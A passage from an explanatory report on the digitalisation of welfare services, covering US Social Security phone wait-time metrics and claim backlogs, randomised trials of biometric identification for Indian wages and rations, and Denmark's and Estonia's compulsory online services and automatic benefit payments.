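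Bisignano, a former Wall Street executive, calls his approach "digital-first" and wants to halve visits to field offices. Besides the phone bot, it includes software that processes Medicare claims automatically from application to decision. By June 2026, the agency had processed more than 340,000 claims this way and was extending the method to some retirement claims (Social Security Administration, 2026). These claims are promising cases for automation because eligibility usually depends on facts the agency already holds, such as age and work history. Disability claims need someone to judge medical evidence, so faster Medicare decisions help disabled applicants mainly if the staff they free up work on disability claims.

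In October 2026 the agency published its results for fiscal year 2026. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), a news summary of the results, reports an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes on the national line, down from 28 minutes two years earlier. Automation handled 40 percent of calls. The backlog of initial disability claims had fallen from nearly 1.2 million to 911,000, and the average claim took 40 fewer days to process. These are large improvements if the figures measure what they appear to measure.

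### How an hour on hold became 16 minutes

The phone figure depends on how the agency counts waiting time. If a caller would have to hold for more than five minutes, the system offers to call back. When a caller accepts the first offer, the agency records a wait of zero minutes, however long the callback takes.

In fiscal 2025, SSA employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who had stayed on hold. Another 23.8 million callers received callbacks. According to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*, people who stayed on hold waited 59 minutes on average. If every callback counts as zero, the average comes out as follows:

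(9.3 million × 59 minutes + 23.8 million × 0 minutes) ÷ 33.1 million callers = 16.6 minutes

The agency reported an average of 15.9 minutes for the year. The match is not exact, partly because the agency counted the time callers spent on hold before accepting a later callback, and it may weight the months differently. But the zeros explain nearly all of the gap between an hour on hold and the published average.

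The SSA Office of the Inspector General also reports that people waited 109 minutes on average for a callback. Counting those minutes gives a very different result:

(9.3 million × 59 minutes + 23.8 million × 109 minutes) ÷ 33.1 million callers = 95 minutes

A callback is easier than waiting on hold because people can do other things in the meantime, but it is less useful to someone who cannot answer a phone at work, such as a cleaner on shift. The system tries three times, and at the end of the day it cancels any callbacks that staff have not made, so the person has to start again.

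Neither average includes the roughly 25 million calls, out of 93.5 million, that ended without service. In most of these the caller hung up, missed the callback or never got one, and in about 3 million the caller got a busy message. The figures count calls rather than people, so someone who got through on the fifth attempt counts as four failures and one success. Some callers may have hung up because they had found the answer online. Still, callers who gave up had waited an average of 22 to 38 minutes, depending on the month.

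Service did improve during the year on all of these measures:

| National phone line | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer, as published | 13 minutes | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Average wait for people who stayed on hold | 51 minutes | 100 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Average wait for a callback | 109 minutes | 152 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Calls abandoned while waiting | 1.6 million | 3.4 million | 0.9 million |

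So the published average showed the direction of change correctly but greatly understated how long a caller would wait. It can also fall without anyone getting help sooner. If every caller immediately accepted a callback, the average speed of answer would be zero even if they all waited two hours for the call. The Cibola Citizen carried an agency statement that the average had reached 0.6 minutes in July 2026. That figure doesn't show whether staff now answer almost immediately or most people who would otherwise have to wait take a callback.

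### Who answers, and whether they can help

Much of the improvement in answer times came from moving field office staff to the national phone line. Staff available for the line had fallen from about 4,700 to just over 4,000 by June 2025. In July the agency added 1,000 field office workers, and the average speed of answer dropped from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in one month. The SSA told Michigan Public (2025) that it was borrowing a small percentage of field office staff and not disrupting local services. A worker and union representative in Staten Island said that those who remained had to take on far more work. The inspector general did not audit the effect on field offices.

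The agency's later figures show that employees on the national line served 40 percent more callers between October 2025 and April 2026 than in the same months two years earlier, while field office employees served 20 percent fewer. In total, the number of callers who reached a person rose by about 12 percent, from 31 million to 34.7 million. That is a gain for an agency with 15 percent fewer staff, though its value to callers also depends on which employee they reached and what that employee could do for them.

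Between July and September 2025, Savin, Freitag and Borus interviewed 52 lawyers and benefits specialists for *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse*. The interviewees worked at 32 organisations that help people claim disability benefits. These advocates mostly ring field offices, because the staff there know the case. Under the new phone system, a call to a busy office could go to another one, where staff could see only part of the file. One advocate waited most of an hour for the office she had dialled, reached a different one, and learned that nobody there could help her. Callers who rang the national line with questions about a specific case were told to ring their local office. Another advocate said it was "pretty easy to get a human on the line", but that the person who answered couldn't help.

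Many advocates said they could not get through to make an appointment, and that some offices turned away people without one, although the agency had promised not to. Appointments could be a month or two away. Offices had also replaced their keypad menus with an AI system that often misinterpreted what callers said they wanted. After a few weeks the advocates learned which word to repeat to reach a person, but a claimant who calls twice a year has little chance to learn this.

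The interviews show how service can get worse while the average wait falls, but not how often this happened. Advocates see the cases that go wrong, and the sample includes far more people from the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic states than from Texas and its neighbours. But all these claimants had a professional to help them, so claimants without one may have fared worse. Savin and colleagues asked each time whether a problem was new, and some advocates praised the callbacks and wait-time estimates. The agency has since given field offices access to each other's files, though some advocates say problems remain.

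The agency's own staff share some of these concerns. Center for American Progress' *The Social Security Administration Is Bleeding Staff* cites a survey from the winter of 2025–26 in which 65 percent of employees said that service quality had declined over the past year. Moving staff to the phones can also delay other work. In February 2026 the SSA told employees who normally process benefits to answer calls, and a union spokesman quoted in Nextgov's *Social Security is directing employees who normally process benefits to answer phones* (2026) feared that claims would pile up. That December, Federal News Network's *Hundreds of SSA employees facing permanent, forced reassignments* (2026) reported that the agency was permanently moving hundreds more staff to improve its phone service. The agency evidently still needed more people to answer the phone, even with automation handling 40 percent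 of calls.

### A smaller backlog

A backlog shrinks when an agency decides more claims or when fewer people apply, and both happened in 2025. The Urban Institute, a research centre, analysed state-level data up to July and found 7 percent fewer disability claims than a year earlier. Deshpande and Li's results suggest that busier offices would lead to such a drop, but the Urban Institute had no comparison group to rule out other causes.

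The agency also decided about 159,000 more claims, an increase of 8 percent, according to Midwest Disability's *Social Security is Denying More Claims* (2025), a law firm's summary of the same analysis. The approval rate fell from 38.7 percent to 36 percent. These figures imply about 812,000 approvals in each year, so the increase in decisions consisted almost entirely of denials.

The staff cuts at field offices probably do not explain most of those refusals. An initial decision took about 230 days on average, so most of the claims that examiners decided by July 2025 dated from 2024, before the cuts. Examiners may have been applying the rules more strictly or working too quickly, or the older claims in the backlog may have been weaker. Some of the advocates suspected haste, and one described a client whose claim the agency refused after the medical examiner cancelled an appointment and the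 agency did not arrange another. If many of the refusals were correct, the applicants at least got their answer sooner, but if many were wrong, the agency cleared part of its backlog by making exclusion errors, and some of those claims will come back as appeals.

The backlog has also stopped falling. It was 853,000 in April 2026, and the agency reported 911,000 for the full fiscal year, which suggests that it grew again over the summer.

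Some people may have accepted smaller pensions because they feared that they would not be able to get help later. In the first half of 2025, more people than usual claimed their pensions early, which lowers their monthly payments for life. The Center for American Progress cites a poll in which 20 percent of those who had claimed early or considered it gave reduced staff or limited access to in-person help as a reason.

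### Choosing what to measure

In March 2025 the SSA's website listed more than a dozen phone measures, including the average time on hold and the average wait for a callback. By July it had removed both. Bisignano told lawmakers that the waiting times were "discouraging" and might put people off calling. A person who reads that the wait is two hours may indeed give up on a problem that a callback would have solved that afternoon. But a realistic figure helps people decide whether to call, go online or visit an office, and the phone system already tells callers how long they can expect to hold.

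The agency's main defence is that its figures are correct. The Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* correctly stresses that the auditors found the published phone measures accurate. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had requested the audit, said Bisignano had lied about waiting times. The audit supports neither a charge of false data nor the impression that callers typically waited 16 minutes. The agency calculated the average correctly by its own definition, but Bisignano and his staff also called it the "wait time", which most people would take to mean the time until someone helps them.

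Counts of activity have a similar weakness. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* sets a target of 575 million online transactions for fiscal 2026. The agency completed about 571 million. One person with a delayed claim may log in many times to check on it, so delays could help the agency meet this target. Until April 2025 the agency also counted each automated phone answer separately, even when one caller received several, so the 65 percent increase in callers served that it reported for fiscal 2025 may be too high.

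The measure closest to a claimant's experience is whether the call solved the problem. In a post-call survey sent only to people who had spoken to an employee, 87 percent of respondents said it had. The agency has no comparable figure for the 35 million calls that automation handled that year, so it cannot say how many of those callers got what they needed and how many gave up.

To find out whether eligible people are better or worse served, researchers could repeat Deshpande and Li's comparison, since some field offices lost a quarter of their staff and others lost nobody. If applications fell more around the offices that lost the most staff, and awards fell even further, the cuts are keeping eligible people from benefits. If applications and awards changed by similar amounts in all areas, the website and the national phone line have probably made up for the missing staff, and the digital-first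 strategy has done what Bisignano says it has. The comparison could mislead if employees were keenest to leave offices that were already struggling. The Social Security Administration's *Disabled worker beneficiary statistics* include national counts of applications and awards, but researchers would need them by area, along with applicants' education and medical conditions.

The quality of the refusals needs a separate test. If appeals overturn a larger share of initial refusals from 2025 than from earlier years, examiners have probably been refusing more eligible people, although this test would miss those who never appealed. For the phone lines, the agency could record how many contacts each claimant needed and how many days passed between the first attempt and a solution, including callbacks and the wait for an appointment. Moving a worker from a field office to the national line would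 then count as an improvement only if claimants had their problems solved sooner.

Such figures also matter in court. In October 2026, *SSA sheds 7,000 jobs as court rejects disability access challenge* (Santiago, 2026) reported that a court had rejected a claim that the cuts unlawfully reduced disabled people's access to the agency. The complaint contained no statistical evidence that the cuts had harmed disabled people more than others. Claimants cannot easily produce that evidence because the SSA holds most of the records they would need.

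## Biometric identification in Indian welfare: two randomised trials

In both American cases, claimants lost benefits when they lost contact with officials, whereas people in rural India could lose money when they dealt with officials. Some of those who paid out wages and pensions, and some of the shopkeepers who handed out subsidised food, kept part of it. State governments tried to stop this by asking recipients for a fingerprint before they received money or grain. The same three economists tested this in randomised trials in Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand. In Andhra Pradesh, people received more of the money due to them. In Jharkhand, fingerprint checks alone did not reduce theft. Theft fell when the state used the records to cut supplies, but many people also lost food they were entitled to.

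### How officials and shopkeepers stole

At the time of the first trial, the National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme promised every rural household in India 100 days of paid manual work a year. A local official called a field assistant recorded who had worked, and the state sent the wages to workers' post office accounts. Many workers, especially those who could not read, left their passbooks with the field assistant, who withdrew their wages and handed out the cash in the village.

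*Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) gives the example of a worker who has earned 100 rupees. The field assistant reports 150 rupees of work, pays the worker 90 and keeps the other 60. The worker may notice the missing 10 rupees but probably never learns of the extra 50, which come from the taxpayer. Some job cards belonged to "ghosts", people who did not exist or had moved away. Others belonged to real people who had received no work and no pay, although the official records showed both.

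Economists use the word "leakage" for money or goods lost between the government and the recipient. Muralidharan and colleagues cite case studies with estimates as high as 70 to 85 percent.

India's food ration programme offers similar opportunities. A household with a ration card collects cheap or free grain from a licensed shopkeeper, known as a dealer. The dealer can hand over less grain than the household is due, or claim to have run out, and sell the rest at the market price. Most households depend on one shop and cannot easily check what the dealer has written in the register.

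### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

Andhra Pradesh began moving wages and pensions onto smartcards in 2006. The banks responsible for eight of its 23 districts made little progress, so in 2010 the state started again there with other banks. This allowed the researchers to choose by lottery which subdistricts went first. They put 112 in an early group and 45 in a late group, which waited more than two years. The trial covered about 19 million people. Because of the lottery, the two groups would probably have followed the same path without the smartcards, whereas Wu and Meyer had to argue that this was true of Indiana's two groups of counties.

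The state changed how people proved their identity and who paid them. Staff took recipients' fingerprints and issued cards that carried a photograph and usually a chip. To collect money, recipients put the card into a small device, which prompted them to scan a randomly chosen finger, compared the scan with the record on the card and printed a receipt. Some devices also announced the transaction in Telugu, the local language.

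Banks took over the payments for a 2 percent commission, and their contractors hired agents to pay people in their own villages. The state wanted these agents to be local women who had finished secondary school and were not related to village officials. The contractors could not always find someone who met every condition, and local officials sometimes tried to influence the choice.

A village switched to the new system once 40 percent of its recipients had cards. The agent also paid recipients without cards, checking their papers in the old way and recording the payments by hand. After two years, about half of all payments in the early areas went to people with cards. The researchers compared everyone in the early group with everyone in the late group, with or without a card, so the results measure the effect of a half-finished programme.

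### More money for workers

| | Late areas | Difference in early areas |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collect a wage payment | 112 minutes | 22 minutes less |
| Delay between work and wages | 34 days | 6 to 10 days less |
| Wages received per household each week | 146 rupees | 35 rupees more |
| Share of wage money lost to leakage | 30.7% | 12.7 percentage points less |
| Share of pension money lost to leakage | About 6% | 2.8 percentage points less |
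| Households with job cards that got work | 42% | 7 percentage points more |

Government spending was about the same in both groups, so the extra wages came from money officials had been taking. Payments also became more predictable, though they still usually arrived after the legal limit of 14 days.

The estimate of wage leakage is less certain than the other results. Muralidharan and colleagues compared official payments on a household's job card with what the household said it had received. In the late areas, households reported receiving more than the official figure, which seemed to imply negative leakage, because they had 1.9 job cards on average and the researchers had checked the payments on only one. The figures in the table correct for this, but the correction added so much statistical noise that the 12.7-point fall was not significant at the usual levels (p = 0.11). The uncorrected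 gap still fell by about 25 rupees a week, and unannounced visits to worksites found more people working in the early areas, although that difference was also imprecise.

Officials seem to have become more interested in running the scheme once stealing from it became harder, contrary to a worry raised before the trial. Previously, about a quarter of the job cards with official payments belonged to real households that reported receiving nothing. This share fell by 8 percentage points. A field assistant could no longer easily collect wages in the name of someone who now had a biometric card, so the simplest way to justify the claim was to give that person work. Budget caps probably stopped officials from making up the loss by inventing new beneficiaries.

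The benefits were also large compared with the cost. In the study districts, the new wage payment system cost about $4 million a year and saved workers time worth about $4.5 million. The estimated fall in wage leakage was worth another $38.5 million, most of which had previously gone to officials.

### What the card did and what the agent did

Some people in the villages that switched never got a card, which helps to separate the effect of the fingerprint check from that of the new agents. People with and without cards both saved 33 minutes per payment, and their wages arrived sooner by similar amounts. The faster service therefore seems to have come from placing a paid agent with cash in the village. Leakage fell only among people with cards, which suggests that the fingerprint check reduced theft.

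This comparison is weaker evidence than the lottery, because people with cards differed from those without them, for example by tending to work more in the scheme. But the result fits how the theft worked. A field assistant could collect a worker's wages by borrowing their passbook, but not when payment required the worker's fingerprint.

Muralidharan and colleagues at first regarded the manual payments as a loophole that let money keep going to ghost households. The share of these households, 11 percent, did not fall significantly. They came to think that the manual payments had also protected real people who had no card or whose fingerprints did not match. The state accepted some payments to ineligible people to avoid excluding eligible ones.

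The researchers found no group that had lost out. When they ranked households by the amount they received or the time they waited, those in the early areas did at least as well as those at the same rank in the late areas. Individual households could still have lost out, because one could have moved down the ranking while another moved up. At least 90 percent of the people who had used or enrolled for the cards preferred the new system, although most also feared that they would lose the card or that the device would not work.

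The state nevertheless almost scrapped the cards in 2013. Front-line officials can report faults that nobody else would see, but here local officials were losing money because of the cards, and they were far more likely to pass on bad stories about them than good ones. The survey helped to persuade the government to keep the cards.

### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

Jharkhand used Aadhaar, a national identity number linked to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. Andhra Pradesh's smartcard programme did not use Aadhaar. It began three years before Aadhaar existed and ran on a separate state database, according to Tech Policy Press' *Aadhaar’s success story deserves a closer look*. The Jharkhand trial is therefore more direct evidence about the system India now uses.

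The same researchers again used a lottery to decide which areas went first. Dealers in those areas received a device that checked a customer's fingerprint against the Aadhaar database before the household could collect its grain. At least one household member needed an Aadhaar number linked to the ration card.

The economists' 2020 working paper on the trial, which covered 15 million recipients, reports that the fingerprint requirement did not by itself reduce leakage. Collecting rations took the average household slightly more time and trouble. Households that had not registered an Aadhaar number beforehand received 10 percent less in benefits on average, though some may have lost all their benefits and others none.

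The difference from Andhra Pradesh makes sense if dealers stole mostly by giving customers less grain than they recorded. A fingerprint shows that a customer came to the shop, but not how much grain the customer took home, so a dealer can record 20 kilos and hand over 17, and the device will still authenticate the sale. The state also continued at first to send dealers the same amount of grain regardless of what the devices recorded, so dealers lost nothing by recording fewer sales.

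### When the records determined the supply

In 2017 Jharkhand began using the records to decide how much grain to send each dealer. It worked out how much the dealer should have left over and subtracted that from the next delivery.

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 kilos a month and its device records 800 kilos of sales. After ten months, 2,000 kilos should remain in the storeroom, so the state sends nothing for two months. If the grain is there, customers lose nothing. If the dealer has sold it on the market, the shop is empty and its customers lose two months of food. The same happens if an honest dealer gave the missing 2,000 kilos to people whose fingerprints failed and recorded it only on paper. The state intended to recover stolen grain from dealers, but dealers could pass the loss on to their customers.

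Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, conclude that corruption fell during the reforms, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point. Some may have missed only a month or two, but for a family that depends on the grain, even one month can mean borrowing money or eating less.

In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and co-authors argue that the researchers' summaries gave the impression of experimental evidence that leakage had fallen after fingerprint checks began, when the trial had produced none. Muralidharan and his colleagues defended their interpretation. Drèze and his co-authors are right on the narrow point, because the lottery tested the fingerprint requirement and showed no fall in leakage. The fall came with the supply cuts, which the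 state did not introduce by lottery, so the evidence for it depends on comparisons over time. Those comparisons still make it likely that the cuts reduced theft, because a dealer who receives less grain has less to sell.

Jharkhand was also cancelling ration cards during this period. The Wire reports that in March 2017 the state's chief secretary said the state would cancel all cards without a linked Aadhaar number. The state's food minister confirmed that officials had cancelled one family's card for this reason, in a case that drew attention after a death in the family. In September 2018 the Supreme Court allowed the government to make Aadhaar compulsory for welfare benefits, and Jharkhand repeated the requirement the following year.

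### Why similar technology had different results

The two states used the money they recovered differently. Andhra Pradesh kept its wage spending the same, so money that officials could no longer steal went to workers. When Jharkhand cut the grain it supplied to dealers, the state kept the savings, and recipients could gain only if dealers became more honest despite receiving less.

The states also treated a failed match differently. In Andhra Pradesh, someone without a working card received money from an agent who checked a paper list, and the state bore the risk of paying a ghost beneficiary. Jharkhand required authentication, so households bore most of the risk that the database was wrong. Manual work and age wear fingerprints down, so failures are not random, and the same people may fail at every attempt, month after month. If a scanner rejected 3 percent of genuine fingerprints purely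 by chance, a person who tried three times would fail every time on only about one visit in 37,000. A large family can send someone else to the shop, which a widow living alone cannot do.

The trials do not show how much each of these differences mattered, because the states also differed in other ways. Cash is easier to count than grain, which passes through a dealer who can give short measure. Muralidharan and colleagues describe Andhra Pradesh as relatively well run, and its senior officials gave the smartcards a lot of attention. They also suspect that the state's slow progress helped, because officials could still steal about 18 percent of the wage money and so had a reason to keep running the scheme.

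### Checking every ration card in 2026

According to central government figures in Kashmir Life's *Centre Says 99.7 Per Cent PDS Ration Cards Aadhaar-Linked*, 99.7 percent of ration cards are linked to Aadhaar and 99.8 percent of ration shops have electronic devices. The share of linked cards can rise when officials link more cards, but also when they cancel unlinked ones. A linked card can still have an incorrect record. A parliamentary committee found discrepancies in 29.1 million ration cards, according to Punjab Kesari (2026).

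The government has since told states to verify every recipient biometrically, a procedure known as e-KYC ("electronic know your customer"). In late September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million 'inactive' ration cards from October* (2026) reported that holders of the inactive cards would have three months to reactivate them through e-KYC. A card is inactive if nobody has used it for six months (Mathrubhumi, 2026).

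A card may go unused because the family has moved, no longer needs the grain or never existed, or because the device kept rejecting the family's fingerprints or the dealer kept turning it away. The records look the same in each case. If a family that was rejected or turned away then misses the three-month deadline, an exclusion error has led to a procedural denial. Tech Policy Press notes that no independent study has cleanly separated the removal of fraudulent recipients from the exclusion of eligible ones. The government could get a good estimate of each by visiting a random sample of the 15.8 million households, including those that do not come forward.

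Some states have resisted the deadlines. In August, Tamil Nadu had verified 96.21 percent of the people on its priority cards, according to Prokerala's *Special fingerprint registration camp at Tamil Nadu ration shops today* (2026), and it opened every ration shop for a day to reach the rest. Daily Thanthi (2026) reports that when the central government ordered a temporary stop to supplies from 1 October, Tamil Nadu told its officials not to cut anyone off. This works like a statewide override, so families do not have to persuade a dealer to make an exception. Later that month, Kerala asked for more time, according to Hindustan Times' *Keralam seeks extension of deadline for ration card e-KYC* (2026).

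States also disagree about how people may prove their identity. Hruthin (2026) reports in *ಮೊಬೈಲ್‌ನಲ್ಲಿ e-KYC ಮಾಡಿದರೆ ಮಾನ್ಯವಲ್ಲ* that Karnataka does not accept e-KYC completed at home on the central government's mobile app. Delhi plans to require a QR code and a face scan before dealers hand over rations, according to Samachar Jagat's *Ration Card Rule* (2026). Face scans could help people with worn fingerprints, but if Delhi makes them compulsory, their effect on exclusion will depend on what dealers are allowed to do when a face does not match.

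Access to rations can depend on what fallback a district offers when fingerprints fail. In June, Punjabi Jagran (2026) reported that one district had put iris scanners in all 471 of its ration shops, mainly for older people and labourers whose fingerprints would not scan. But anyone who has had a lens implanted in their eye since enrolling in Aadhaar must update their record first, and older people are the most likely to have had this operation. According to Jagran (2026), Kushinagar district in Uttar Pradesh lets older people collect rations with a one-time code sent to a mobile phone if both fingerprint and eye scans fail, but they need their own phone or someone else's they can rely on.

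Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026) reports that a Ministry of Social Justice notification of 14 October lets people receive scheme benefits without Aadhaar. But a different ministry runs the ration programme, where people whose fingerprint checks fail still depend on the exceptions their state or district allows.

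## Denmark and Estonia: compulsory self-service and benefits paid without an application

Denmark requires its residents to deal with the state online, but a national law gives many people who cannot do so an alternative. India's ration programme, by contrast, leaves exceptions to states and districts. Denmark and Estonia also pay some benefits using facts already in government registers, so many people never have to fill in a claim or submit documents that an office could lose. Automatic payment works less well for people whose circumstances do not match the records. Many of those who struggle online rely on their families.

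### The duty to go online

Between 2012 and 2015 Denmark passed four laws that made online self-service compulsory in 89 areas of public administration. It has since added more, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Obligatorisk digital selvbetjening i lovgivning og administration* (2026), official guidance for ministries and agencies. For example, residents now have to go online to order a health card or apply for a building permit.

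Since 2014 Danish public authorities have also sent most of their letters to an online mailbox called Digital Post. Life in Denmark's *Digital Post*, an official guide for residents, says that everyone aged 15 or over must read it. A message legally counts as delivered once it is in the mailbox, so someone who never logs in can miss a hospital appointment or the deadline for an appeal.

Danish residents log in with MitID, the national digital identity, which 96.6 percent of people over 15 have. In early 2026, 4.86 million people were on Digital Post, the digital mailbox, and another 238,479, or just under 5 percent, were exempt, according to the Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Numbers and Statistics*. The Copenhagen Post's *Quarter of a million people ignoring their digital post* (2015) reported half a million exemptions soon after the mailbox became compulsory.

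### How to get an exemption

To leave Digital Post, a resident normally goes to the municipality with identification and signs a declaration that at least one of the legal grounds applies. The grounds include a physical or cognitive disability, language difficulties, practical trouble getting a digital identity, and having no internet connection or no computer or smartphone at home. A resident who cannot go in person can send a relative with a power of attorney, according to the City of Copenhagen's *Digital Post*. The exemption lasts until the person chooses to rejoin.

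Until June 2023, exemption from Digital Post covered only letters. Someone who could not use an online form usually had to ask for an alternative each time, and an official judged whether special circumstances justified one. Since then, anyone exempt from Digital Post has had a right to an alternative on that ground alone. The authority decides whether to offer a phone call, a meeting or a paper form, but under the guidance it should choose something the person can use. The right does not cover the courts' online portals, business matters, or services for which the law provides no alternative.

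People still on Digital Post must persuade an official each time they want to use a paper form. Some do not use Digital Post themselves but stay on it so that a relative can read and answer their messages. An older man whose daughter does this can get her help from her own home, but he has no automatic right to a paper form. He would gain that right by leaving Digital Post, but his daughter would then have to come and read his letters.

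PostNord, the state-owned postal company, stopped delivering letters on 1 January 2026 and left them to private operators, according to Swissfederalism's *Farewell to paper mail in Denmark*. Ældre Sagen, Denmark's main organisation for older people, told the transport minister in its letter *Hjælp til de mennesker, som er fritaget for digital post* (2025) that members and volunteers were unsure how they would send and receive post. It was most worried about people exempt from Digital Post, many of whom could not look up the new arrangements online.

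### One agency for benefits

From 2012 Denmark also moved pensions, housing benefit, family benefits and parental leave pay from its municipalities to one national agency, Udbetaling Danmark. The municipalities still helped people who came in person. They also decided who could avoid the agency's online forms, so a pensioner might have to visit the municipality for permission to send the agency a paper form.

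In Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om en skattefri seniorpræmie* (2025), a bill from October, the government proposed letting people already exempt from Digital Post get the alternative directly from Udbetaling Danmark, starting in January 2026.

The split also affects the officials who still meet the public. *Borgeren i den digitale velfærdsstat* summarises a book from Magtudredningen 2.0, a Danish research programme on power, and draws on observations in municipal service centres. In 2014 staff were teaching people to use the forms themselves, in the hope that the need for help would gradually disappear, but it did not. Staff now explain systems that other authorities run and calm people who are frustrated by them, which one employee described as putting out fires.

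### From a birth to a payment

In 2019, Estonia stopped requiring parents to apply for family benefits. When parents register a birth and name the child in the population register, the Social Insurance Board, the Estonian benefits agency, checks which benefits the family is due and emails the parents an offer. The Board pays once a parent logs in and accepts. In ERR News' *Parents no longer have to apply for family benefits*, the Board's head, Egon Veermäe, said the principle was that the state should not ask again for information it already has.

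With the offer, parents no longer have to find out for themselves which benefits exist, and they can claim them with one login. It also saves staff time. Nortal, the company that built the system, reports in *Estonia moves towards a seamless society with proactive public services* that an application could take up to 65 minutes of manual work before the change. Parents must still confirm the offer online, according to West Tallinn Central Hospital's guidance for new parents, *Riiklike peretoetuste ja vanemahüvitise taotlemine*. Those who miss the email can claim later and receive up to six months of back payments.

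Denmark pays a tax-free senior bonus to people who keep working after they reach the state pension age, and they usually don't have to do anything to get it. Employers already report wages and hours to a national income register. Udbetaling Danmark pays the bonus automatically if the register shows at least 1,560 paid hours in the first year, or about 30 a week, at a high enough hourly wage. In 2025 the first payment was 48,555 kroner, or about €6,500.

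| | Estonian family benefits | Danish senior bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Parents register and name a child | Someone works for a year past pension age |
| Main record | Population register | Income register |
| What the person does | Accepts an emailed offer online | Nothing |
| Who still has to apply | Families who do not clearly meet every condition | Self-employed people and those counting hours worked abroad |

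Both benefits suit this method because they depend on facts already on record. A rule that calls for judgment, like the one on the cleaner's "normal weekly income", would be harder to automate. Danish governments have tried to write fewer such rules. Since 2018 all new legislation has had to follow seven principles, including clear rules, reuse of data and room for automatic processing. The principles make decisions faster and more predictable, but they also give lawmakers a reason to prefer conditions that can be checked against a register over conditions that fit people's circumstances better.

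### Families and workers outside the categories

When separated parents in Estonia shared the care of a child equally, the Board could not pay them in turn unless the parent already receiving the benefit agreed. The Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional, according to the official text of the *Family Benefits Act* in Riigi Teataja. Better data would not have solved the problem, because the rule assumed that one parent should receive the benefit.

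Parents of a stillborn child are entitled to a childbirth allowance, but an offer made only after a child is named would not reach them. The Act therefore requires the Board to verify the stillbirth through the health information system and then notify the parents.

Families from outside the European Union still have to do much of the old paperwork. Their benefits end when their residence permits expire, and parents must apply again after each renewal, according to the Estonian Social Insurance Board's *Family benefits for non-EU arrivals*. If family members' permits expire on different dates, the parents must do this several times. Each renewal works like a recertification, with the same risk of a procedural denial.

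In Denmark, self-employed people have to apply for the senior bonus because their profits appear only in the annual tax statement. People who worked in another European country have to send payslips, contracts or tax documents, because foreign employers do not report to the Danish income register.

Wrong data can also stop an automatic payment without the person noticing. Suppose a woman works 1,600 hours after pension age, but her employer reports 1,500. She falls below the threshold in the register, so she is not paid. As she never applied, she may get no refusal letter and may not know that the bonus exists. Indiana's claimants received poor explanations, but they knew that they had lost something. An agency could find some of these errors by writing to people who fall just short and asking them to check their hours.

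Governments can also use registers to stop payments to people who are not entitled to them. Estonia cancelled child benefits for nearly 3,000 children, most of them living abroad, according to Via Baltica's *Estonia*. This ends mistaken payments if the families have left, but a family whose registered address is out of date could lose money it is due.

### Who struggles online

Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Borgere der har svært ved den digitale kontakt med det offentlige 2025* (2025) estimates that 16.5 percent of people aged 15 to 89 have difficulty with the digital public sector, down from 18.3 percent a year earlier. These include the 6.5 percent who do not use public digital services at all. Only a third of these non-users are exempt from Digital Post, so about 4 percent of the population neither use the services nor are exempt. The agency's January 2026 guidance puts the share of adults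 with some degree of difficulty higher, at about 20 percent.

Age matters most among people with little schooling. According to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Borgernes møde med den digitale offentlige sektor* (2025), which uses 2024 data, 62 percent of people aged 75 to 89 with only basic schooling had difficulty, compared with 18 percent of those with a long university education. Among people aged 15 to 24, the figure was 19 percent. They could use the technology but were less likely to have tried the services or to know what each authority does.

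The agency judged that 60 percent of everyone who struggled, including people who never go online, would also struggle if contact were not digital. But among struggling users who had needed help in the past year, 60 percent said they needed it mainly because contact was digital. A simpler website would probably help many people, but others seem to need someone to tell them where to start.

In a November 2025 survey cited by Magtudredningen 2.0, 7 percent of the population, or nearly 400,000 people, said they did not apply for benefits they were entitled to because they would have to do so digitally. The survey relies on people's own belief that they were eligible, and some might also have given up on a paper form. Even if only half of them were right, the number losing benefits would be close to the number exempt from Digital Post.

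### Who does the remaining work

Among struggling users who had needed help in the past year, 66 percent got it from family or friends, 28 percent from an authority's phone line, 27 percent from staff at a service centre or library, and 9 percent from health or care workers. Only 1 percent used an authority's online chat, so a better chatbot would probably not reach many of them.

Magtudredningen 2.0 also lists drop-in centres, caretakers, small phone shops and social workers on housing estates among the helpers. Some of the work the state no longer does has moved to people it does not pay, as happened with the library volunteers in Muncie.

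Denmark tries to make family help safe through digital powers of attorney, which let relatives help under their own names. There were 3.99 million active powers in August 2026, but these covered only 187,269 pairs of people, or about 21 powers per pair. In 2025 fewer than half of the people who struggled knew about this option. About 7 percent had no close relative, and the official count of relatives does not show whether the others had one able and willing to help.

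Under Denmark's principles for digital inclusion, people who cannot go online should not become dependent on others against their will. Yet an older man who asks his daughter to handle a claim may have to show her his income, debts or medical results. He may prefer her help to a stranger's, but he has less choice about what she knows. The surveys record who received help but not who would rather have managed alone, so they cannot show how much independence people have lost.

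### Fraud control in the benefits agency

Udbetaling Danmark also uses data about residents to look for fraud. In *Coded Injustice* (2024), Amnesty International reported that the agency used up to 60 algorithmic models to select people for investigation. One, "Really Single", looked for people who claimed as single but might be living with a partner. Another looked for ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Amnesty argued that the agency was conducting mass surveillance and risked discriminating against migrants and people with unusual living arrangements.

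The agency replied that using citizenship as a factor was not processing sensitive personal data. It also rejected Amnesty's view that the system probably fell under the EU's ban on social scoring. Amnesty could show that the models used questionable factors but, without full access to the code and data, could not measure how often they wrongly selected people from each group. The agency could help settle this by publishing how many people in each group it investigated and how many of those it had overpaid.

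The legal basis for such work may change. In autumn 2026 the Danish government consulted on a draft law on public bodies' use of AI to process personal data, according to Telecompaper's *Denmark publishes draft bill on use of AI by public organisations*. EU limits on automated decisions would still apply.

### Registers, skills and trust

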